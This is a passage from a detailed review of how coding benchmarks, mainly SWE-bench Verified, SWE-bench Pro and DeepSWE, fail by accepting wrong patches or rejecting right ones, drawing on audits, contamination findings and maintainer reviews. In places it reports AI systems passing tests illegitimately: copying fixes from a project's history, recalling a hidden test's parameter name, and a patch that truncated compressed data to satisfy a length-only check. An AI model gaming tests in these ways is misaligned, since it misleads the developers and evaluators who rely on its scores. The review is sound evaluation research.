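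The ranking of the models is another reason to doubt that the tests mainly measure the ability to write classes. If they did, GPT-5 should have been clearly ahead of Qwen 2.5 Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024. Instead, GPT-5 scored 60 points lower on the older real classes than on ClassEval, which leaves it at about 28% at most, while Qwen scored 53 points lower, which leaves it at 30% or more.

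None of this proves that the tests are unfair, but a researcher could easily check by taking the developer's own class, renaming every attribute that the skeleton doesn't reveal, updating the class's code to match, and rerunning the tests. The class would do the same job as before, so each new failure would identify a test that a model could pass only by guessing a name. Other code in the project may depend on some of those names, but a model can't determine that from the skeleton alone.

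*OpenClassGen* (2026) offers a larger sample, pairing 324,843 real Python classes with their skeletons, but a score on it would still depend on how the generated code was tested.

### Docstrings and similar classes

Rahman and colleagues also gave the models skeletons with some or all of the docstrings removed. Full docstrings raised the pass rate by 0.4 to 3.1 points compared with none. Only two of the 56 comparisons between full docstrings and the reduced versions were statistically significant. Removing every docstring left the pass rate unchanged in 2,267 of 2,615 cases, each case being one class written by one model.

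The researchers conclude that docstrings matter little to most models. But in CoderEval, rewording the descriptions was enough to lower ChatGPT's score on the Java tasks by eight points, and it would be odd if deleting a description had less effect than rewording it. The models may have inferred most of what they needed from method names, or the tests may often have failed for reasons that no docstring could have prevented, such as a hidden attribute name or a missing project function.

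Retrieval helped somewhat more. For each newer class, the researchers found the two older classes with the most similar skeletons and added their complete code to the prompt. With partial docstrings, this raised the pass rate by 4.3 points on average, and the gain was significant for five of the seven models. The average gain was 3.6 points with no docstrings and 1.6 points with full docstrings, and no model's gain was significant in either case.

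Rahman and colleagues infer that retrieval works best when the documentation is incomplete, because the model has a gap to fill but enough information to understand the examples. The evidence for this is thin, since gains of 4.3 and 3.6 points are nearly the same and the study had too few classes to detect small effects reliably in the other two conditions. The retrieved classes came from other projects, so they could show a model how developers usually write such a class but not what get_domain() does. The small gains are therefore weak evidence of how much code from the class's own project would have helped.

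The kinds of errors three models made changed noticeably when they had partial docstrings and retrieved examples. Their total failures fell by 13%, with 60 fewer AttributeErrors, but ImportErrors rose from 2 to 7. The researchers think the models copied imports from the examples without checking that they were available.

### Seen and unseen classes

The models did no better on the older classes, which they may have seen in training. Averaged over classes, six of the seven scored slightly higher on the newer ones. The difference was significant only for GPT-OSS, at 9 points.

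This is decent evidence that the models hadn't memorised these classes. A model that had memorised a class would also have memorised its attribute names, which would be a large advantage if the tests use them. It is weaker evidence about contamination in general, because CodeSearchNet stores separate functions and a model may never have been trained on them combined in a class. The newer half may also contain older code, as Corso and colleagues' sample may have. Some of the code in the newer half may be AI-written, which could make it easier for other models to reproduce.

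### Other benchmarks that use the reference as the oracle

Three other benchmarks also take their expected results from a reference implementation, but each deals with a different weakness of the method.

| Benchmark | Where the inputs come from | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| RealClassEval | Pynguin's search for coverage | Pynguin reruns each test and drops results that change |
| EvalPlus | A language model, plus automatic changes to existing inputs | A filter removes inputs that break a precondition |
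| R2E | A language model | The tests must pass when the developer's function is compared with itself |
| RepoExec | Automatic generation | High coverage, and the model gets the code that the function depends on |

According to Rahman and colleagues, EvalPlus, a 2023 extension of HumanEval, multiplied the number of tests by 80 and lowered the pass@k of 26 now-outdated models by up to 28.9%. Two open models overtook ChatGPT, which had scored higher than both on the original tests.

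The precondition filter would have removed the triangle tests with negative sides or lists of words. It would not have removed the averageRating test for a product without reviews, because that input is valid, and the test would still require 0.0.

*R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) uses differential testing. It runs the developer's function and the model's on the same inputs and compares the results, instead of storing expected results. GPT-4 Turbo writes the inputs and any setup the function needs, such as temporary files. The benchmark has 246 Python functions from 137 repositories, with an average of 11.5 tests per function.

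Running both functions together avoids some false rejections. If a function returns today's date, a recorded result would be wrong tomorrow, but the two functions would still agree. Pynguin's rerun catches results that change from one moment to the next, such as memory addresses, but it wouldn't catch a changing date.

Before using a test, Jain and colleagues check it by comparing the developer's function with itself. The generated sets of tests passed this check for 52% of functions that depend only on code in their own file and 35% of functions that need other files. When GPT-4 Turbo also had to predict the expected results, the rates were 35% and 31%, so using the developer's function as a reference helped much more with the simpler functions. The check also makes the benchmark less representative, because functions that are hard to test are the most likely to drop out.

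A quarter of the errors in the rejected tests came from comparisons that failed even though both sides ran the same code. In Python, two objects with identical contents can count as unequal unless their class defines what equality means. R2E's tests therefore often compare chosen properties rather than whole objects. In one example, a function lists the signal recordings in a folder, and the test compares the number of entries and the size and position of each one. This makes the test less likely to reject code over an internal detail, but it will miss any error in a property GPT-4 Turbo didn't choose. The researchers also had a model make the docstrings more specific, which should leave fewer requirements unstated.

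RepoExec, released in 2024, uses generated tests and gives models the project code that each function needs, which removes much of the guesswork that SubdomainMiddleware would involve. Base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, wrote more correct code, while instruction-trained models made better use of the code they were given. RepoExec's tests have high coverage, so they should miss fewer mistakes than RealClassEval's, but they may also enforce more of the developer's unstated choices.

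## SWE-bench: tests that accept wrong code and tests that reject right code

Generated tests like RealClassEval's can fail a model's code over details that no developer cared about. Developer-written tests have faults too, and the best evidence comes from SWE-bench, whose tests researchers have audited both for wrong code that they accept and for right code that they reject. In this 2023 benchmark, an AI system has to resolve a real issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. It can edit any number of functions and files, so SWE-bench grades changes to a project rather than single methods.

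### Two sets of tests

Each of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other people review before it becomes part of the project. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the project as it was before the fix, but not the tests. It then writes a change, called a patch. The developer's own patch is the reference implementation.

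SWE-bench grades a patch with two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's patch, so they check whether the issue is resolved. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the developer's patch, so they check whether a new patch breaks existing behaviour. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both sets.

Suppose the online shop's averageRating method had lost its "(double)", and a customer complained that reviews of 4 and 5 stars gave an average of 4.0. The developer puts "(double)" back and adds a test that expects 4.5. The new test is the fail-to-pass test, and the old one, with reviews of 3 and 5 stars, is the pass-to-pass test.

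| Patch | Fail-to-pass test (expects 4.5) | Pass-to-pass test (expects 4.0) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Gets 4.0 | Gets 4.0 | Not solved |
| Always returns 4.5 | Gets 4.5 | Gets 4.5 | Not solved |
| Restores "(double)" | Gets 4.5 | Gets 4.0 | Solved |
| Restores "(double)" and removes the check for an empty list | Gets 4.5 | Gets 4.0 | Solved |

The last patch is a false acceptance because a product without reviews used to get 0.0 and now gets NaN. NaN is a defensible answer for a model that writes averageRating from its comment alone, but a complaint about fractions doesn't justify changing the result for products without reviews. When the task is to change a working project, the existing behaviour is part of the requirement even if nobody wrote it down. Comparing a patch with the developer's is therefore fairer here than it was for RealClassEval, at least for behaviour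 that the issue doesn't mention.

Most of the audits use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench from August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, professional developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for fair tests and clear descriptions, with three reviewing each task, and 500 were kept. This screening missed most of the faults described below.

### The developers' other tests

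To save work, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed, though a project usually has many more. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the test files on 877 patches from three AI tools (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They ignored tests of coding conventions, such as checks for stray spaces, and reran the relevant tests 20 times with the developer's patch to rule out flaky ones.

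Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developer's patch passed. Removing them lowered the tools' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of the 68 changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data, and Django's existing decoder couldn't read the result. A developer had written a test that would have caught this, but it was in a file that the pull request hadn't touched.

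A benchmark can fix this fault by running every test that concerns behaviour. That still leaves the mistakes that no developer's test covers.

### Comparing a patch with the developer's

To look for those mistakes, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which applies differential testing to patches. The approach comes from program repair. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), Ye, Martinez and Monperrus call it random testing with ground truth (RGT) and credit it to a 2015 study by Shamshiri and colleagues. Two tools generate tests that record how a Java program behaves with the developer's patch, and any repair patch that fails one of these tests counts as wrong.

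Ye and colleagues ran about 4.5 million such tests on 638 patches from 14 repair systems. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches (72%) that earlier researchers had judged wrong. They also raised six false alarms over patches labelled correct.

The labels were unreliable. Three repair systems had produced the same patch for one bug in a charting library. One research team had labelled it correct, another wrong, and the third unknown. Outside programmers then judged it wrong. After an email discussion with Ye and colleagues, the teams that had chosen "wrong" and "unknown" agreed that it was correct.

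RGT's generators don't know which behaviour a patch changes, so many of their tests are beside the point. PatchDiff aims its tests at the change:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which of them reach a function that either patch changed.
2. For each of those tests, it notes the first function that the test calls in the project's own code. It keeps up to ten of these functions, preferring those closest to the change.
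3. It gives both patches and the surrounding code to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if it always passes with one and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests. Pynguin, which generated RealClassEval's tests, found no differences. However, Wang and colleagues could try it on only 133 patches because of the Python version it needs, and it crashed on 93 of them, apparently because of a bug in Pynguin itself. The comparison therefore shows more about how hard it is to run a general test generator on old projects than about how good its tests would have been.

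### Twenty-two wrong, four right and fifty-one uncertain

A patch can differ from the developer's and still be correct, so the researchers read 77 of the 260 patches along with the issues they were meant to fix. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. One of these was for SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had reported that creating a point with automatic simplification switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the coordinates were real numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. The developer had corrected the check instead. Six more of the 22 resolved the issue only for some inputs, and the rest contained plain errors or harmful changes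 that nobody had asked for.

Two of the four correct patches differed only because the developer's patch included a change unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff used inputs that the program was never meant to handle.

A typical uncertain patch concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure contained a canvas, an object tied to a window on the screen. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out of the file, so a figure loaded from the file has none. The developer's patch makes the canvas available again after loading. The person who reported the issue asked only for the crash to stop, and didn't mention what should happen to the canvas.

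The estimated share of wrong patches depends heavily on these 51 uncertain ones. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of patches are wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by about 6 points. Applying a rate of 22 in 77 to the 260 patches gives about 74 wrong ones. Another 23 had failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff had found no difference, which brings the total to 97 of 877. This calculation treats every uncertain patch as right. If they were all wrong, the total would be about 270 patches, or 31%, and the inflation would be about 18 points.

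Better tests can't narrow that range without a decision about what the software should do. Matplotlib's maintainers could make that decision, but the AI tools had no way to ask them. Maintainers have since reviewed some SWE-bench patches. Wu and colleagues recommend that studies keep an "uncertain" label instead of forcing every patch into one of two groups.

Later papers can easily mistake a patch that behaves differently from the developer's for one that is wrong. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues for the claim that 29.6% of passing patches are "behaviorally incorrect". That figure is the share that behaved differently, and Wang and colleagues confirmed a mistake in fewer than a third of those they read.

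### A gap in Django's tests

*Probe to Generate* has a clear example of a wrong patch that passed. Django's `escape()` function finds characters that have a special meaning in web pages and replaces them with codes. The change requested in one issue was to turn an apostrophe into `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Browsers treat the two codes alike, so this looks like a change to one function.

Another function, urlize(), turns web addresses in a text into links. It often receives text that escape() has already processed, so it has to convert the codes back before it can process an address. The developer updated both functions. Trae, an AI coding agent, updated only escape(), so urlize() still looked for the old code. The benchmark's test checked only what escape() returned, so Trae's patch passed.

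PROBE, the tool that Li, Xu and their colleagues built, looks for such gaps without needing a wrong patch from an AI system. It uses mutation testing to create variants of the developer's patch. If a variant passes the existing tests, PROBE prompts a language model to write a test that the developer's patch passes and the variant fails. In this case, a variant that altered urlize() passed the existing tests, and the new test checked the finished link. Trae's patch also failed that test. To avoid tests that enforce incidental details, PROBE rewrites the developer's patch without changing its behaviour and discards any test that the rewritten patch fails.

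At least one variant passed the existing tests in 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This overstates how often a wrong patch would pass, since some of these variants may behave correctly and others may contain mistakes that no AI system would make. PROBE produced a valid new test for 211 tasks, or 42%. Adding these tests lowered the ten best agents' scores by 4.2% to 9.0%.

### Results lost in the log

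A benchmark can also record the wrong result after the tests have run. SWE-bench uses short programs to find the results in the log, the text that the tests print as they run. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these programs often misread the log.

In one Django task, the log has a test's name on one line and its description and the word "ok" on the next. The program that reads the log was written to read each result from a single line, so it recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a passing test. In another Django task, it misread 55 of the pass-to-pass tests in this way. The benchmark uses these names to look up the tests a patch has to pass, so it can miss a failure in a test recorded under the wrong name.

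UTBoost corrected the programs that read the test logs, which changed the list of required tests in 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, though only 79 patches that had passed turned out to have failed. GenProg's early results had suffered from the same kind of fault, and in both cases the grades would have been wrong even with perfect tests.

Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write extra tests. In a task from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The developer's test removed values from both columns at once, so it did not catch an agent's patch that crashed when only one column had a missing value. In SWE-bench Verified, the extra tests exposed gaps in the original tests for 26 tasks and rejected 92 patches. Together with the corrected logs, they brought the number of false acceptances found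 to 169. The top two agents on the leaderboard, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, then tied at 53.6%.

### Stricter tests make both kinds of error visible

*SWE-ABS* used GPT-5 to write tests for lines that the existing tests missed. GPT-5 then wrote wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. These patches came from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

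The new tests also had faults. SWE-ABS automatically looks for tests tied to the developer's patch, such as those that require the exact wording of an error message. After that step, the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and still found such tests in 53. They revised or removed the faulty checks before calculating the final results. Dropping the 53 tasks instead would have reduced the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so nearly a quarter of the rejections come from about a tenth of the tasks.

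Even the paper's main example is debatable. An issue asked Django's developers to simplify how Django passes a password to the command-line program for the PostgreSQL database. The developer's patch converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't. This matters only if someone has entered the password as a number. SWE-ABS added a test with a numeric password, and all 25 failed it. Converting the password is sensible, but the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. Whether the 25 patches are wrong depends on whether Django's developers ever committed to accepting numeric passwords, and Wang and colleagues were uncertain about this kind of question.

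Tests that nobody checks by hand can reject many right patches. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write tests for 619 issues and ran the tests on 82,579 patches whose official grades were known. The tests by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. Those by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the right ones. Each agent's tests classified all of a task's patches correctly in at most a tenth of the tasks.

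In this study, a patch is "right" if it passed the official tests and "wrong" if it failed them. The researchers had screened those tests, but they can still contain mistakes. In one example, the issue was that Caddy, a web server, failed to start if a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol's test required an error when the setting was empty, which nobody had asked for, and so rejected a patch that the official tests accept. It also ignored the order of the addresses, and so accepted a patch that the official tests reject, even though the issue doesn't specify an order.

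In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems. An AI agent lists what the task description requires, reads a patch that has passed, and writes tests for requirements that the patch may violate. It keeps only tests that the developer's patch passes, to confirm that the expected results are right. A second agent then discards any test that checks for something the description doesn't require.

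The next table compares the estimates of false acceptance in SWE-bench Verified.

| Audit | Passing patches | Share found wrong | What decides that a patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three tools | About 11% (estimate) | Failed developer tests, or researchers' reading of a sample, with uncertain patches treated as right |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041, from 30 agents | 19.8% | Failing a new test, after corrections by hand |
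| Yao and colleagues | 805, from GPT-5.6-sol | 7.6% | Failing a new test that two AI agents trace to the description |

The patches come from different systems, so the table can't show whether newer models make fewer hidden mistakes. The standards also differ. For the two lower figures, a doubtful patch counts as correct when the description is unclear. The tests in SWE-ABS follow the developer's patch more closely. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, their audit by AI agents confirmed only about half of its rejections. The agents can miss mistakes, so some of the other rejections may also have been justified. Even by the lowest figure, GPT-5.6-sol's score falls from 80.5% to 74.4%.

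### Tests that ask for more than the issue

All of these audits start with patches that passed, so they can't find correct patches that the original tests rejected. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) instead examines the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

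| Result of the review | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details that the description doesn't give | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions or fixes that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious problem found | 40.6% | 56 |

In total, 82 tasks (59.4%) were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described because of a serious flaw in the tests or the description. The task counts are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

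One over-strict test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a project's classes. An issue asked for these diagrams to show the types declared in type hints, and the developer wrote a helper function for this called get_annotation. The test file imports get_annotation by name at the top. If a patch does the same job with a helper called read_type_hint, or with no helper, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct. A model could avoid this only by guessing the name, much as it would have to guess hidden attribute names in tests like Pynguin's.

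The example for unstated requirements comes from SymPy. Given a, n and p, its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x such that x to the power n leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 for a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. This solution is correct because 0 to the fifth power and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

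A model can fix this by adding a check for a remainder of 0. But the developer's pull request resolved three issues, and also made the function work when p isn't prime. The tests cover all three issues, while the task description contains only the one about the missing zero. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

Fixing the Pylint task would require rewriting the test so that it checks the diagrams instead of the helper. The SymPy tests may be fine, and adding the two missing issues to the description would make that task fair.

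The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a strong model kept failing them, and tests that reject right answers are one cause of failure. Unfair tests are therefore bound to be more common in this sample than among the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably. If none of those 362 had a serious flaw, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because a task that a model always solves can still have tests that are too lenient, and the audit didn't check those tasks.

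If all 82 tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6% by honest means. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so at most 2.7 of the remaining 19.1 percentage points would have been achievable.

### Passing a test from memory

Some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible, probably because of contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks. One came from a Django issue that asked for web forms that let people edit existing records without adding new ones. The developer added a setting called edit_only, and the tests use that name even though the task description doesn't require it.

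In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter called edit_only in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It used that name and passed. A programmer who had never seen the later versions could have written an equally good feature under another name and failed.

Contamination and over-strict tests therefore worsen each other's effects. A fair test would have accepted any sensible name, so the model's memory would have mattered less. This test instead separates systems that have seen Django 4.1 from systems that haven't, and the result is weak evidence of how well either can program.

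To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the developer's patch, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment verbatim from the original code. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, recited both the description and the patch.

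OpenAI also says GPT-5.2 recalled one patch exactly, but the published text shows that the model reproduced the new condition correctly and put it in the wrong place. The patch stops Django from searching its database when a login attempt lacks a username or password. In the developer's version, Django first checks whether the username arrived under another label, such as "email", and stops only if it finds nothing there. In GPT-5.2's version, Django stops before making that check, so a site that passes an email address under that label could no longer log anyone in. A model that has seen an answer is more likely to pass, but it may still have to work out part of the solution.

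OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same.

A model that never saw the developer's fix in training can still find it during the test if the project's history includes later changes. When the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access, according to its documentation, *SWE-bench Verified*. Wu and colleagues point out that contamination and weak tests are separate problems that need separate evidence. Deleting the history doesn't remove what a model remembers from training, and a model with no memory of the fix can still pass a weak test with wrong code.

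### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and published the results in 2026, after mid-June, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. These percentages refer to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. They could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

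OpenAI sorts the flaws into four types: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, tests that check too little, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the description fails.

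Some of the tasks marked as broken can still be passed. If they were all impossible, no system could have scored above 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers', but the best system scored 80.3%. It must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents marked as broken and at least 105 of those that the engineers did. Some of these will have had tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. In others, the system may have guessed an unstated detail from the style of the surrounding code.

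A model may also copy a solution instead of writing its own. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had taken the solution from the project's history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit and didn't name a replacement.

OpenAI's counts probably understate false acceptance. Yao and colleagues examined 751 patches by GPT-5.6-sol that had passed SWE-bench Pro's tests and found that 219 (29.2%) violated a stated requirement, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* had already found weak tests about as often in a sample from SWE-bench Pro as in SWE-bench Verified. Harder tasks evidently don't come with better tests, and tasks with more requirements have more that the tests can fail to cover.

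Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, whose creators wrote both the tasks and the tests from scratch. This removes the mismatch between an issue and a pull request written for another purpose, and models have no published fix to remember or copy. Some of its tests are still weak, however. Yao and colleagues rejected 1,240 (43.5%) of the 2,848 DeepSWE patches that had passed. In one task, a program had to produce compressed data, and the test compared only its length with that of another compressed file. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patch passed by cutting off the end of the data until it was short enough, which made the file impossible to decompress.

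## Developers, maintainers and language models as graders

A human reviewer would probably have rejected the DeepSWE patch that cut off the end of the compressed data. Three studies show how reliable human and language-model reviewers are. For *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2019), Le, Bao and colleagues recruited 35 professional developers from outside the projects. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed patches to their own projects. Crupi and colleagues had eight language models judge code for the CoderEval tasks that remained after their audit.

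| Readers | What they saw | What they had to decide | Code they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 outside developers | The generated patch, the developer's patch, the source files and the failing tests | Whether the two patches behave alike | 189 patches, with five verdicts on each |
| Four maintainers | The patch as a pull request on GitHub, with its author hidden | Whether they would merge it | 296 AI-written patches and 47 by developers |
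| Eight language models | The task description, the signature and the code | Whether the code does what the description asks | 2,686 functions |

### Thirty-five developers and 189 patches

The patches came from eight program repair tools, including GenProg, and fixed bugs in 13 real projects. Le and colleagues divided the developers into seven groups of five, mixing junior and senior people, and gave each group its own set of patches, 27 per person. The developers had agreed to spend up to an hour, or about two minutes per patch. For each patch, they answered "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" to the question "Is the generated patch semantically equivalent to the correct patch?"

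All five developers gave the same answer on 118 of the 189 patches (62%), rejecting 95 and accepting 23. A majority rejected 152 patches and accepted 35, and there was no majority on the other two. The average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.69, about the same as between the two inspectors who graded the Java methods in the study by Corso and colleagues.

The developers agreed more often about wrong patches than about correct ones. Excluding "I don't know" answers, at least one person voted against the majority on 12 of the 35 accepted patches (34%) and on about 20 of the 152 rejected ones (13%). This makes sense because a reader needs to find only one difference to reject a patch, but must rule out every difference that matters to accept it.

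Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had voted against a majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without mentioning how the others had voted. Of the eight who replied, five switched to the majority's answer. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression, one had found a small difference that other people might ignore, and one thought the two patches had similar intentions. The last two had applied different standards, so a second look wouldn't make them agree.

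The researchers who built the repair tools had already labelled the same patches, and their labels matched the developers' majority verdict in 89% of cases. Where they differed, the tool builders were usually more lenient. Among the patches with a majority verdict, the tool builders had called 43 correct, and the developers rejected 10 of those. The developers accepted only two patches that the tool builders had called incorrect. The tool builders had labelled competitors' patches as well as their own, so these totals don't show whether they favoured their own tools.

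One of the disputed patches, which the tool builders called correct and the developers called wrong, was for a stopwatch. When someone stops the watch, the program should record the current time, unless the watch is already suspended and has a time on record. The developer's patch checks whether the watch is running. The generated patch checks whether the recorded time is −1, the value that stands for "none yet". The two patches behave the same only if the recorded time is always −1 when the watch is running and never −1 when it is suspended. To confirm this, a reader has to check every other method that changes the recorded time, which is a lot to do in two minutes.

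Tests from two generators together flagged as wrong 51 of the 152 patches that a majority of the developers had rejected, and none of the 35 that a majority had accepted. The tool builders had labelled one of those 51 correct and three "unknown". Le and colleagues therefore recommend running generated tests first to remove the clear failures and having people read the rest.

### Why agreement doesn't reveal the requirement

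High agreement is good evidence that the developers' verdicts weren't arbitrary. But they judged whether two patches behave alike, not whether the generated patch is acceptable.

Suppose five developers compare two versions of the online shop's averageRating method, one that returns 0.0 for a product without reviews and one that returns NaN. All five would rightly say that the versions aren't equivalent, but their agreement wouldn't show whether the shop needs 0.0. Asking 30 more developers wouldn't help if none of them knew how the shop uses the number.

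Le and colleagues didn't ask the original developers, partly because some of the fixes dated back to 2006 and the developers might have forgotten the details. They argue that the patches were small enough for outsiders to assess, and only 5.9% of the answers were "I don't know". These are fair reasons to trust the verdicts on equivalence, but Wu and colleagues point out that agreement among people who don't maintain a project doesn't directly reveal its unwritten specification.

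### Four maintainers and the decision to merge

Maintainers are better placed to supply missing requirements because they decide what their software should do. METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from pytest (a testing tool) and one from Sphinx (a documentation tool). The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

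The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would in ordinary work, except that they couldn't run the projects' tests. METR told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader and asked them not to mark patches down for lacking new tests. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection.

METR also mixed in 47 developer-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Standards may have changed since the original merges, and reviewers differ in what they accept. A refusal to merge is therefore weak evidence that code is wrong.

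To allow for this, METR divided every merge rate by the rate for the developers' patches:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. Averaged over the five models, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%.

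The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, and the 95% confidence interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. Dividing by those values instead would give a gap of roughly 15 or 29 points, so a gap remains across the whole range. METR notes that its margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old patches, in which case the true baseline is lower than 68% and the adjusted gap is smaller.

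### Faulty code and untidy code

Only some of these rejections bear on functional correctness. The maintainers could choose from three main reasons:

- The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- The patch breaks other code in the project.
- The code quality is poor, for instance because the code is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions.

The first two reasons are about what the code does. A patch that a maintainer rejected for the third reason may work perfectly, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure the share of tasks on which the tests accepted wrong code.

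The difference matters when comparing models. Claude Opus 4 produced hardly more patches that passed the tests and satisfied the maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. But on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one passed them and fell short only on code quality, a clear improvement in functional correctness that barely shows in the merge rate. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed the tests rose sharply, but the maintainers also found more patches that had passed without properly resolving the issue.

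Before any adjustment, the maintainers rejected about 60% of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. The audits of SWE-bench Verified in the previous section found 8% to 20% of passing patches wrong. If a similar share were wrong here, most of the rejections would have been about quality or taste. The comparison is rough because the patches came from different systems and a maintainer may see a fault where an outside auditor would be uncertain. The maintainers also didn't run the tests, so they could have missed bugs or suspected ones that weren't there.

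METR also had the maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a patch worth merging for only one of the issues. OpenAI's audit was much less favorable to the tests, with reviewers finding serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they examined, but both results can be right. OpenAI's reviewers assessed the tests and descriptions, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. Being worth merging is also a higher standard than working correctly, so some of the other patches may have been functionally correct. Finally, with only 27 issues, METR's result is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

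METR says the study doesn't compare AI with people on equal terms, because the models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise a patch after feedback. Nor does it take the gap as evidence of a fixed limit on what the models can do, since better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when it counts only the leading models of their time. The study used a single benchmark and one way of running the models, and newer models have since replaced all five.

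### Eight language models judge CoderEval

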